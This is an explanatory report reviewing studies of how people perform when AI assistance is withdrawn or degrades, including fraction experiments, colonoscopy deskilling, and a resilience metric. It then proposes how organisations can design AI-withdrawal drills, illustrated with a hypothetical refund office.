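Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran three experiments in which they took an AI assistant away from people partway through a set of problems. For the first, they recruited 354 people in the United States to work through 15 fraction problems. A randomly chosen group had GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first 12 problems but not the last three, and the control group had no help on any of them. The researchers had given GPT-5 every problem and solution, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. Anyone could skip a problem, and pay did not depend on right answers.

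The second experiment repeated the first with some improvements, and the third used reading comprehension questions. The table shows how people did on the last three problems, when nobody had help.

| Experiment | People analysed (AI group, control group) | Solved, AI group | Solved, control group | Skipped, AI group | Skipped, control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fractions | 185, 120 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
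| 2. Fractions, with a pretest | 308, 277 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| 3. Reading | 85, 83 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerated the difference. To exclude people who could not do basic fractions, the researchers dropped anyone who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people in the AI group could pass by copying the AI's answers. This rule and an attention check removed 43 of the 163 people in the control group (26 per cent) and only six of the 191 in the AI group (3 per cent). The exclusions therefore removed the weakest members of the control group but left most of those in the AI group.

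In the second experiment, everyone first tried three easy problems without help, and the researchers excluded people who got all three wrong. Exclusion rates were then similar, at about 12 per cent of the AI group and 13 per cent of the control group. The control group also had a sidebar with worked examples, which was removed at the same time as the AI. With these changes, the gap in problems solved shrank from 17 percentage points to six, which is the better estimate for fraction problems. That gap was still statistically significant, but the gap in skipped problems was not.

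Liu and colleagues treat skipping as a measure of persistence that is independent of ability, because wrong answers carried no penalty. This seems only partly right, since people are also more likely to skip a problem when they have no idea how to start. Skipped problems counted as unsolved, and in both fraction experiments extra skipping accounts for about half of the gap in problems solved. Wrong answers account for the rest, so giving up does not fully explain the gap unless people also became careless.

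The researchers suggest that instant answers make unaided work feel slow, and that people who never struggle with a problem do not find out what they can do. They did not test either idea. Lack of practice is a simpler explanation. The control group had just worked through 11 or 12 similar problems, while many people in the AI group had copied the answers. One of the three test problems was an exact repeat of an earlier one. Lack of practice would still be a concern for an organisation whose staff let an AI do the work every day, but this explanation suggests that some regular work by hand would help.

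How people had used the AI also seemed to matter. In the second experiment, the 61 per cent of the AI group who said they had mainly asked for answers later solved 65 per cent of the test problems. Those who had asked for hints or explanations solved 76 per cent, about the same as the control group, and those who had ignored the AI solved 89 per cent. But people chose for themselves how to use the AI, and ignoring it is unlikely to have improved their skill with fractions. Those who ignored it were probably better at fractions or more determined to begin with, even though the short pretest found no significant difference.

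*Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (Li, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern among people playing Connect Four and Othello. Players who asked the assistant directly for solutions tended to do worse without it later, and those who thought aloud tended to do better. These findings are also correlations, so a manager cannot assume that telling staff to ask for hints would protect their skills.

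Liu and colleagues describe the AI's removal as unannounced, but their instructions told participants that ChatGPT would not be available for some problems. The removal was therefore like a drill that is announced without a time. People given no warning might have done worse.

### Four days at work without it

Oh and colleagues asked 10 heavy users in South Korea, six of them students, to stop using AI chatbots for four working days in a row. Participants wrote in an online diary when they felt the urge to use one, and the researchers interviewed them afterwards.

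Participants often underestimated how long a task would take without AI. Some postponed work until the four days were over. One graduate student stopped trying to write perfect English in messages to a professor. Others asked colleagues for help, which they had avoided because they thought it would be a nuisance, and two found people more helpful than the AI. Some also felt that they understood their work better or that it was more their own.

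The study did not score speed or quality, so it cannot show how much worse anyone's work became. Participants also knew the dates and chose whether to take part. One student said she would not have joined if she'd had a coding assignment, because she had never done one without ChatGPT. The study therefore did not test her on the task she expected to fail. Hospital drills have a similar gap because they miss the busiest nights.

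The diaries are still useful for deciding what to measure. A manager who counted only finished tasks would miss lower standards, and one who checked only the quality of finished work would miss postponed tasks. Postponement becomes less useful in a longer outage, as deadlines pass and the delayed work piles up.

### Do experts lose skill while they use AI?

The most widely discussed evidence about experts comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. AI systems mark suspected growths on the screen. Doctors judge their performance by the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma, because doctors with higher rates prevent more cancer.

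In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI for colonoscopy in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months or so before and after its introduction. Doctors found adenomas in 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations before and 22.4 per cent of 648 after, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The fall remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex.

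The study was observational. It used past records and had no comparison group of doctors who never got the AI, so another change at the same time could have caused the fall. One large change was that Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity for people on their waiting lists. The number of examinations the researchers counted rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas, or busier doctors may have looked less carefully. The researchers had no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which might have helped to settle this.

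The examinations with AI add to the doubt. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of them, compared with 28.4 per cent before they had AI, although the difference could be due to chance. If the difference is real, either the doctors had lost so much skill that the AI could not make up for it, or something about the patients or the workload had changed.

Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), also warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, adds that the season may have affected the results, since the study compared one three-month period with the next.

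In a letter, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) accept the finding but interpret it differently. In their view, when a tool reliably does part of a job, people practise that part less and pay more attention to the rest. A doctor might spend less effort scanning for growths and more on exposing the whole lining of the bowel. They argue that this becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is missing or wrong. They recommend scheduled periods of work or simulation with the AI off, and separate audits of performance with and without it. In a reply published alongside the letter, the Polish researchers called their study hypothesis-generating and asked for rigorous trials.

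A later Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such loss. Thirteen doctors carried out 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The researchers counted the examinations in which a doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

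| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly worse after losing the AI than before getting it. This is evidence against a large and lasting loss of skill, but it does not refute the Polish result, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any harm may fade once the AI is gone. The experienced Norwegian doctors also did not do measurably better with the AI, so they may never have relied on it much.

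The trial could also have missed a real loss. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28 per cent to about 23 per cent. The less experienced doctors were still learning, and their growing skill could have hidden some harm. The measure also leaves out polyps smaller than 5 millimetres, which a less watchful doctor might miss first.

A three-year Japanese study also found no decline in detection without AI, according to *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter commenting on the study. But in the same data, examinations without AI found invasive cancer at more than twice the rate of those with it, and the letter suggests that the AI may have drawn doctors' attention to trivial growths. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a review, calls the evidence on loss of skill inconsistent, which seems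 fair.

### When the AI stays on and gets worse

People can perform worse with bad advice than with no advice. In *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026), Shaoshan Liu proposes the Resilience Stress Test to measure this harm. (He is not the Liu who led the persistence experiments.) He applied the test only to data from five earlier studies.

The method compares people's performance after the AI gets worse with their own performance before. It produces two main numbers:

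- Depth of loss, *D*, is one minus the lowest performance relative to the baseline. If people fall to 60 per cent of their earlier level at the worst point, *D* is 0.40.
- Functional resilience, *FR*, is one minus the average relative shortfall over the whole period. A period in which people match or beat their baseline counts as no shortfall.

Two groups can have the same *D* but very different *FR* if one recovers quickly and the other stays at its lowest point.

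In the chess study, 100 people made 30 decisions each, choosing a move first without help and then again after seeing the AI's advice. For one group, the AI was right 80 per cent of the time for the first 20 decisions and 20 per cent of the time for the last 10. This group's final choice was a good move at a rate of 0.696 in decisions 11 to 20. The rate fell to 0.208 in the next five and then rose to 0.328 in the last five. The calculation takes four steps:

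1. Divide each later score by the baseline: 0.208 ÷ 0.696 = 0.299, and 0.328 ÷ 0.696 = 0.471.
2. Subtract the lower result from one to get the depth of loss: *D* = 1 − 0.299 = 0.70.
3. Find the average shortfall. The two shortfalls are 0.701 and 0.529, and their average is 0.615.
4. Subtract the average from one: *FR* = 1 − 0.615 = 0.385.

At the worst point, the players had lost 70 per cent of their earlier performance, and over the ten decisions they kept an average of 38.5 per cent of it. Their first choices, made before they saw any advice, showed no comparable drop, so the loss came from following bad advice rather than from forgetting how to play. The players began to adapt, but of those with a high enough baseline for the calculation, only about one in 12 got back to 90 per cent of it by the end.

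Both numbers depend on choices that an organiser could make after seeing the results. Using the first 20 decisions as the baseline instead of the second ten raises *FR* to 0.443. A longer test would probably have raised it too, if players had continued to improve.

The chess baseline also includes the benefit of good advice, so the numbers combine the harm from bad advice with the loss of good advice. Suppose a player chooses well 70 per cent of the time with a good AI and 50 per cent alone. If the AI starts giving bad advice and the player responds perfectly by ignoring it immediately, *D* is still 0.29.

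Shaoshan Liu's second method avoids this problem by comparing each person's judgement before and after seeing wrong advice. In a study of art judgements, people were right 51 per cent of the time before seeing the wrong advice and 34 per cent afterwards. In a dermatology study, whose participants averaged 15.5 years' experience in the field, accuracy fell from 51 to 44 per cent.

People who ignore all advice avoid being misled by bad advice but lose the benefit of good advice. In the art study, those who did best when the AI was wrong tended to do worse when it was right. A test that includes only bad advice would favor people who ignore all advice.

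### Disruption, motivation or skill

People can perform poorly without AI for several reasons, which need different remedies. Those disrupted by the change may need a few hours to adjust, while those who have lost a skill need training. The studies differ in which of these problems they could detect.

| Problem | How it shows | What a study needs to detect it | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
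| Immediate disruption | Performance drops at once and recovers as people adjust. | Several measurements after the change. | The chess data, though for bad advice rather than absent advice. |
| Lost motivation | People skip, delay or settle for less, although they could do the task. | A free choice to give up, and then a good reason not to. | Liu and colleagues counted skipped problems, but never offered a reward for solving them. |
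| Lasting loss of skill | People still do worse weeks later, even when they try hard. | A test before they use AI, a similar group that never uses it, and a later retest. | Pedersen and colleagues tested doctors before and after, but had no group that never used AI. |

The Polish study cannot distinguish a loss of skill from a loss of attention. Doctors who have come to expect a marker on the screen may look less carefully when it is off, even if they still have the skill to find the growths without it.

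Taking the AI away shows only what people can do now. As Heydari (2026) points out in *Adaptive Complementarity in Human–AI Systems*, it does not show what they could have done if they had never used it, since they would have had different practice. Estimating that requires a comparison group without the AI. Liu and colleagues had one, but only for about 15 minutes. Most workplaces can't create one because everybody already uses the tool.

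A steady decline over several tests without AI would suggest fading skill more strongly than one poor result would, provided that the tests were equally hard and the team had not changed. Di Santi and Florida (2026), in *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems*, propose regular "AI-off" assessments and a measure of drift, which is the change in unaided performance divided by the time between tests. If a team's accuracy without AI fell from 80 per cent in January to 74 per cent in July, it would be drifting down by one percentage point a month. They tested their measures only in a computer simulation.

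### What these studies leave out of a workplace

In every study of complete loss, people knew the AI was gone because the sidebar vanished, they had agreed to stop using it, or the system was off for the day. They didn't have to discover the failure, find out how far it extended or decide whether to wait for the AI to return. Announced drills also tend to leave out these parts of a real failure.

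The tasks were small enough for one person to do by hand. When the AI was switched off, the Polish doctors still had a camera, their training and the usual time slot. An office that uses AI to handle five times as many claims with the same staff would be more like the hospital laboratory, which had too few people to process its tests by hand.

The studies also tested people separately, so they could not show what happens when one team's delay holds up another. In Oh and colleagues' diary study, participants coped partly by asking coworkers, who still had their own AI, for help. In an office-wide outage, those coworkers would have been trying to catch up with their own work.

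## How can a realistic drill of AI withdrawal be designed?

A realistic drill takes AI away from whoever is at work, on a day they did not choose, and lasts long enough for unfinished work to pile up. Before it starts, the organisers write down what they expect staff to manage, so that the result can prove those expectations wrong. Few organisations seem to do anything like this, and no known study compares announced with unannounced drills of AI withdrawal. A design therefore has to be inferred from aviation, hospitals, software companies and banks, and nobody appears to have tested such a design as a whole.

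### What organisations and regulators do now

No AI Fridays, a website that asks software teams to switch off their AI assistants one day a week, is the nearest thing to a regular drill. Its creator, writing as chief executive of htmx, a tool for building web pages, reports making the practice compulsory there. The main aim is to keep programmers' skills from fading, and the site gives no results. Because the day is fixed, programmers can leave awkward tasks until Monday. No Sloptober (2026) challenged people to give up AI tools for the whole of October, at home and at work. Work is harder to postpone for a month, but volunteers probably expect to cope without the tools.

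Professional advice is more ambitious but mostly general. InfoQ (2026), a site for software developers, recommends simulations and other regular practice so that engineers can still deal with failures as AI takes over more of that work. Scopelliti's *What Happens When AI Becomes Part of the Crisis?*, an article for the Business Continuity Institute (a professional body for people who plan for disruption), suggests rehearsing the loss of AI, and then a harder case in which the AI is running with all its permissions but is wrong. The article does not describe anyone carrying this out.

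A committee of British MPs noted that the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority ran no cyber or market stress tests specific to AI, according to Regulation Tomorrow (2026), a blog on financial regulation. Breeden (2026) replied for the Bank, in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, that it was working to include AI scenarios in its cyber and operational testing. An industry taskforce that the Bank supports had also published two scenarios for firms to test themselves against, but these concern attackers who use AI rather than the loss of AI at a bank. In Singapore, the financial regulator has proposed guidelines under which firms would need contingency plans for AI from outside suppliers, according to *Singapore*, a summary by the law firm Bird & Bird, though a firm could presumably write such a plan without ever switching its AI off.

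### Write down a claim that could fail

A drill can test a claim about working without AI if the claim names the function, the minimum level of performance and the duration. For example, in a hypothetical office, 20 staff use an AI system to process 400 refund requests a day. The manager could claim that without AI they can process at least 200 requests a day for three working days, with serious errors, such as paying the wrong person or refusing a valid refund, in no more than 4 per cent. A claim that staff would go back to working by hand if the AI failed is too vague to test, because processing even one refund a day by hand would satisfy it.

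The minimum should be based on what customers need, not on what staff will probably manage. RSM (2026), a consultancy, advises hospitals to define the least they must do in a full week without an important supplier, including which procedures can go ahead and which must wait. It recommends tying thresholds to staffing, beds and the number of cases. Similarly, the office could decide that customers in financial difficulty come first and that small refunds can wait a week.

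How long the fallback must last depends on the kind of loss. *What does disaster recovery look like in an AI-centric world?* (Slater-Robins, 2026) reports that overlapping outages at three large AI companies in September 2026 lasted around two to three hours. After a major computer failure or cyberattack, hospital downtime averages more than four weeks, according to *Would your hospital survive 48 hours without Epic?* (DHInsights, 2026). A fallback claimed to last three days would cover the September outages, but not a cyberattack that caused four weeks of downtime or a legal order that banned the AI for a month.

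### Choose what will go wrong

An office can stage each of the four kinds of AI loss differently:

- **Complete loss.** Organisers block access to the AI.
- **Rationing.** Organisers cap each person's daily use of the AI and watch which cases people spend it on.
- **A changed model.** Staff work through old cases with a different model and their usual saved instructions.
- **Worsening advice.** Organisers mix wrong answers into copies of old cases. They should never put them into real ones.

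If an AI agent issues refunds by itself, the drill should also test whether people can take back control from it. Scopelliti lists five things they must be able to do: notice that the agent is behaving abnormally, cut it off from the systems it can act on, withdraw its permissions, carry on without it, and work out what it did. The last is easy to forget, but if the agent has spent the morning applying the wrong refund limit, staff who take over at noon need to know which customers it affected.

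A drill that starts by switching off a working agent tests only whether people can carry on without it. To test whether they notice when the agent is failing, organisers can let a copy of it make mistakes in a simulated system, such as issuing wrong refunds, and time how long it takes someone to question one. Scopelliti argues that a shutdown switch has limited value if nobody realises in time that they need it.

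### Find the AI that nobody listed

Switching off the office's main assistant may leave plenty of other AI running, some of it in suppliers' software. Kerner (2026) reported in *When Microsoft went down, the phone picked up the slack* that Microsoft's outage in November 2026 disrupted businesses that were not its customers. The same could happen with AI if, say, the company that checks the office's customers for fraud relies on the same model as the office's assistant. Organisers can ask each important supplier what would stop working if its AI provider failed. They should also list the saved instructions, settings, login systems and connections that their own AI needs because, as Slater-Robins points out, organisations cannot restore all of these themselves.

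Other uses of AI will be unofficial. Microsoft, which sells an approved alternative, reports in *Rise in ‘Shadow AI’ tools raising security concerns for UK organisations* that 71 per cent of UK employees had used consumer AI tools at work without approval. An outage may push more people towards them. *Looking for workarounds* (Kelly, 2026) reports figures from CultureAI, a software vendor, on the November outage, which also disrupted Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot. One in 11 Copilot users switched to another AI tool. Of those, 40 per cent chose a free account or a tool that needed no account, and a third of that group entered personal or sensitive business data. If the figures are right, roughly one Copilot user in 80 put such data into a free tool.

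One in 11 would be about two people in an office of 20. If they quietly used a chatbot on their phones during a drill, the manual fallback would look better than it is, and customers' details might leak. Heydari points out more generally that an organisation may control its official AI system while people keep other channels open. Blocking well-known AI sites on the office network will not stop someone with a phone. It probably helps more to tell staff beforehand that nobody will get into trouble for admitting what they used, and that the organisers want to know which tasks led them to use it.

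The fallback may also contain AI. Staff might search the manual with an AI tool, or ring a helpline where a chatbot answers. The simplest check is for one person to process a single refund from arrival to payment without AI, writing down every tool they use. No Sloptober's rules can help that person spot AI, because they include uses that people may not recognise, such as reading the summary at the top of a page of search results.

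### Measure people before the drill

Organisers need to know how well staff work with and without AI. Past requests are good test material because the right answers are already available. Each person does some requests with AI and some without, and organisers assign them at random so that the easy ones do not all end up in one group. Suppose each person processes 20 requests a day with AI and 13 without. An office of 20 people could then process 260 a day without AI, 140 fewer than with it, even if everyone were calm and well prepared.

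Performance with AI and performance without it both need to be measured, because the difference between them can mislead. Heydari gives an example in which performance with AI falls from 90 to 85 while performance without it falls from 80 to 70. The apparent benefit of the AI grows from 10 points to 15, so a manager who tracked only that benefit would think things were improving, even though people are doing worse both with and without the AI.

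The baseline should also record people's performance hour by hour. In the theoretical paper *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance*, Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) accept that people relearn a lost skill faster than they first learned it, but worry that a sudden failure allows no time for relearning. Someone who processes four requests in the morning and nine in the afternoon is probably rusty, and a little regular practice may be enough. If the afternoon count is still four, the person may never have learned to do the job by hand.

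### Give less notice as people improve

Staff should first practise the fallback in announced drills. Organisers can then hide the date, and later the kind of failure too. If staff faced both surprises before they had practised and did badly, the organisers would learn little about why.

| Stage | What staff know | What organisers hide | What the office must show before moving on |
|---|---|---|---|
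| Announced practice | The date, the failure and the procedure | The details of the requests | Twenty staff, with no extra help, reach the minimum level and stay within the error limit. The organisers can restore the AI quickly. |
| Unknown date | Within the next three months, the AI will become completely unavailable | The day, the hour and the duration | Staff on duty meet the full claim twice, once on a busy day, and start the fallback without prompting. They have practised each other kind of failure separately. |
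| Unknown failure | A drill will take place within the next six months | The date and the kind of failure | There is no further stage. Staff have to identify the failure as well as meet the claim, and later drills use other failures. |

Even announced practice should vary the requests and the order of problems, since varied practice seems to prepare people better for surprises. If staff pass two drills without knowing the date in advance, the office can reasonably try a harder one, but two passes are still compatible with a fallback that fails up to 78 per cent of the time, by the calculation for a perfect record. The office should also return to announced practice after a big change, such as a new model or the departure of several experienced staff.

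An office that starts with announced practice loses its only chance to see how staff would react unprepared. Organisers could instead begin with a surprise hour without AI, in which a few people work on copies of old requests. This would give a useful baseline, as long as nobody treated it as a test that those people had failed.

Organisers of an AI withdrawal drill also have an advantage over hospitals that stage mock emergencies, because the AI really is unavailable and they only need to withhold the reason. Staff may still cause trouble outside the office, for example by telling customers about an outage or paying an engineer to come in. The IT help desk therefore needs someone who knows about the drill and can intercept calls about the outage.

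### Set limits, then let it run

A small control team runs the drill. One member can restore the AI, another watches what happens to customers, and another keeps a record. None of them should be among the 20 staff, and they should agree on stop conditions before the drill begins. For the refund office, these might be:

- a customer in financial difficulty waits more than a day;
- more than 600 requests are waiting;
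- more than 15 per cent of a checked sample contain serious errors;
- a real emergency needs the staff or the control team.

If the drill stops because too many requests are waiting or have been handled wrongly, the office has failed to meet its claim, and the organisers should record this. A drill that stops for an unrelated emergency neither supports nor refutes the claim, but the organisers should still record the reason.

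Drill organisers should also practise restoring the AI before they withdraw it. Slater-Robins asks how an organisation can tell that a recovered AI system is fit to use again. The control team could give it 20 old requests with known answers, and reconnect it only if it handles them as well as it did before.

An hour's drill is much too short for this office, because staff could skip their breaks, put off the difficult requests and catch up after lunch. By the second day of a longer drill, they would also have the previous day's requests to handle and calls from customers asking where their money was. Tiredness may take longer to show. The drill should therefore last as long as the fallback is claimed to last, if customers can tolerate it. If they cannot, the office can run a one-day drill that starts with a simulated queue of 400 old requests, the backlog that two days at 200 would have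 left. This would reproduce the pressure of a backlog but not the tiredness.

### When the AI should stay on

An organisation should not switch off a live AI system for a drill if a mistake could seriously hurt someone before anyone could correct it, if the AI catches dangers that people often miss, or if the organisers cannot restore the system quickly. It also should not do so if the unaided baseline is already below the safe minimum, because the drill would put people at risk to confirm what the organisers already know.

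A hospital that uses AI to pick out urgent scans, for example, could ask a doctor to read each scan and record an opinion, then show the AI's result before anyone acts on that opinion. The hospital would learn how well the doctor reads real scans without the AI. The doctor has to read the scan first because an opinion given after seeing the AI's answer is no longer unaided. The hospital should not turn the AI off to see what doctors miss, since patients would lose its benefit.

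Hospitals already practise for the loss of electronic records in a similar way. Becker's Hospital Review quotes a clinician who writes notes on paper while a supervising colleague enters them in the computer, and the two may then swap. The electronic record stays complete while both people practise. Parallel work like this takes two people's time and removes most of the pressure, because everyone knows the computer is still working.

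A simulation can recreate some of the pressure of real work. Organisers could replay a busy day from last year at its original speed, with colleagues phoning in as impatient customers. They could also surprise staff by having the AI start to give wrong answers halfway through an afternoon of ordinary training. Landman's team surprised airline pilots with a stall in much the same way.

### Scoring the refund office

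Suppose the office holds an announced drill and later a surprise one, each lasting three days. For the announced drill, the manager borrows four people from another department. All the figures are invented.

| | Normal work with AI | Announced drill | Surprise drill |
|---|---|---|---|
| People working | 20 | 24 | 20 |
| Requests processed per day | 400 | 320 | 200 |
| Share with serious errors | 2% | 3% | 10% |
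| Requests processed correctly per day | 392 | about 310 | 180 |
| Depth of loss, *D* | | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Functional resilience, *FR*, over the three days | | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Backlog after three days | 0 | 240 | 600 |
| Working days needed to clear the backlog | | 3 | 7.5 |

In the surprise drill, staff processed half the normal number every day, so *D* (the worst fall) and *FR* (the average share kept) are both 0.50. The backlog takes two steps:

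1. The office receives 400 requests a day and processes 200, so 200 go unprocessed each day. After three days, 600 are waiting.
2. Once the AI is back, staff can process 480 a day. New requests take up 400 of these, which leaves 80 for the backlog, and 600 ÷ 80 = 7.5 working days.

If the office counts only finished requests, it meets its claim of 200 a day in both drills. It would have met the claim in the announced drill even without the borrowed staff, because 20 people working at the same rate would have processed about 267 requests.

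Counting errors changes the surprise drill from a pass to a failure. The claim allowed serious errors in 4 per cent of requests, but staff made them in 10 per cent. The office could discover this by checking a random sample of 150 of the 600 finished requests. If it found 15 serious errors, the true rate would probably lie between about 6 and 16 per cent, which is still above the limit. At a 10 per cent error rate, three days of work would contain 60 bad decisions. If staff had to redo all of them, the backlog would rise to 660 and take 8.25 days to clear. Some customers would also have gone without money they were owed.

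*D* barely reflects any of this, rising only from 0.50 to 0.54 when calculated from correct requests alone. Errors therefore need their own limit, because a combined score can look acceptable despite them if enough work is finished.

The choice of baseline matters more. The surprise drill's 200 requests give a *D* of only 0.23 when compared with the 260 that staff could process by hand in calm conditions. Of the 200 requests lost each day, 140 would have gone unprocessed even in calm conditions, because 20 people cannot process as many by hand as they can with AI. Only more staff or fewer requests would reduce that shortfall much. The other 60 could be due to surprise, poor preparation or a bad week, and practice might recover some of them.

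*FR* also depends on when the organisers stop measuring. If they include the 7.5 days of catching up, when staff work faster than normal, *FR* rises from 0.50 to 0.86, even though the drill is the same and customers are still waiting for most of that time. Shaoshan Liu warns against reporting *FR* without also stating the task, the baseline, the change in the AI and the period of observation.

Neither *D* nor *FR* shows whether people are getting better or worse. If one team processes 240, 200 and 160 requests on successive days, and another processes 160, 200 and 240, both have a *D* of 0.60 and an *FR* of 0.50. But the first team is tiring and the second is learning, so they would probably be in very different positions by the second week. The office should keep the daily figures next to the scores.

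On those figures, if a loss lasted 20 working days and staff went on processing 200 requests a day, 4,000 would be left waiting. Clearing them at 80 a day would take the office another 50 working days.

### Repair, then break something else

After the drill, but before the group discusses it, each person should write down when they first noticed a problem and what they thought it was. Otherwise, people may adopt the most confident person's account. The control team can compare these notes with its own record of events. If most of the errors came from a printed guide that gave last year's refund limit, for example, the remedy is to replace the guide and make someone responsible for updating it, which is much cheaper than retraining 20 people.

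The office should then repeat the same failure on a few old requests, changing as little else as possible, to check that the new guide works. The next full drill should use a different failure, because people who do well on a repeated one may only be remembering it. If the AI was completely unavailable in the last drill, it could stay on in the next one and start recommending refunds that are too large.

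### Cost, customers and cheating

Drills use up some of the time the office bought AI to save, but the loss can be small. If each of the 20 staff worked by hand for one day a month, the office would process 140 fewer requests out of about 8,000, or just under 2 per cent. With the AI back on, staff could catch up in less than two days. An AI-free Friday every week would reduce output by 7 per cent, which is harder to justify just to keep a fallback ready, though a team might want it for other reasons.

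A full surprise drill is more disruptive because it leaves 600 customers waiting. The office can protect most of them by taking the AI away from only five people. Those five normally process 100 requests a day and would manage 50 at the surprise drill's rate. The other 15 can handle 60 extra requests a day, so the control team can quietly give them copies of the requests the five have not reached. The five still see their own queue grow, but the customers get their refunds. The five also need to sit apart from their colleagues, who could otherwise use AI to look things up for them. This smaller drill cannot show how the office would cope if everyone lost the AI at once, which would also strain the managers and the help desk.

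People may also cheat, or make sensible choices that distort the results. Staff can pick the easiest requests so that they complete more of them, and a manager who hears a rumour of the drill can clear the queue the day before. Keeping bonuses independent of the score helps most, but organisers can also hand out requests in order of arrival, settle the staff rota before choosing the drill date, and record what kinds of requests remain unfinished.

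### Why not use a second AI provider?

If one AI provider has a short outage, switching to a second would probably be better than working by hand. The refund office might process close to 400 requests a day that way, instead of 200. During one Copilot outage, customers waited or switched to another approved tool, according to CRN's *Microsoft Copilot Outage Disrupts Users, Company Investigates*. The head of an IT services company told CRN that a single vendor should never become a single point of failure. An approved second tool also gives staff less reason to paste customers' details into a free one.

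However, two providers can fail on the same morning. On 3 September 2026, outages at ChatGPT, Claude and Grok overlapped, according to Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026). OpenAI blamed a routing error, Anthropic blamed an infrastructure problem, and SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, reported an outage at its computing centre in Memphis. Some Grok services were down for about three and a half hours. Nobody has confirmed a common cause, and the overlap may have been a coincidence, though Walker (2026), in *Widespread AI outage underway*, called it unusual for all three to fail at once. SpaceXAI also apologised to other companies that use its computing centre. Two AI services with different names may run in the same building, and a customer should ask whether they do before paying for one as a backup to the other.

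Even a rare shared failure can take out both providers for longer than all the chance overlaps between their separate outages. Suppose each of two providers is down for 0.5 per cent of the office's 2,000 working hours a year, or 10 hours. If their failures were unrelated, both would be down together for only about three minutes a year. A single shared outage of two hours would add 40 times as much.

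A second provider also would not help if the office's own internet connection or login system failed, or if a court banned the use of AI to decide refunds. It might not help if managers had to stop using AI because they no longer trusted its decisions. Someone would then have to work out which refunds were wrong, and people who have never processed one by hand may struggle.

The second provider needs testing too. Instructions written for one model may work badly on another, and a contract that nobody has used for a year may not cover customers' personal data. The office could send a small share of its requests to the second provider every week and compare the decisions. This would reveal most problems before the office had to depend on that provider.

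With a second provider in place, the office may not need all 20 people to stay in practice. Suppose 60 of its 400 daily requests come from customers in financial difficulty. Five people could handle these by hand, since together they can process 65 a day, and keeping eight in practice would allow for holidays and illness. If those eight worked by hand one day a month, the office would process 56 fewer requests, or 0.7 per cent of its monthly work. An organisation whose customers could safely wait a month might keep no manual ability at all, but it should then state that its fallback is to stop work, and rehearse doing so.
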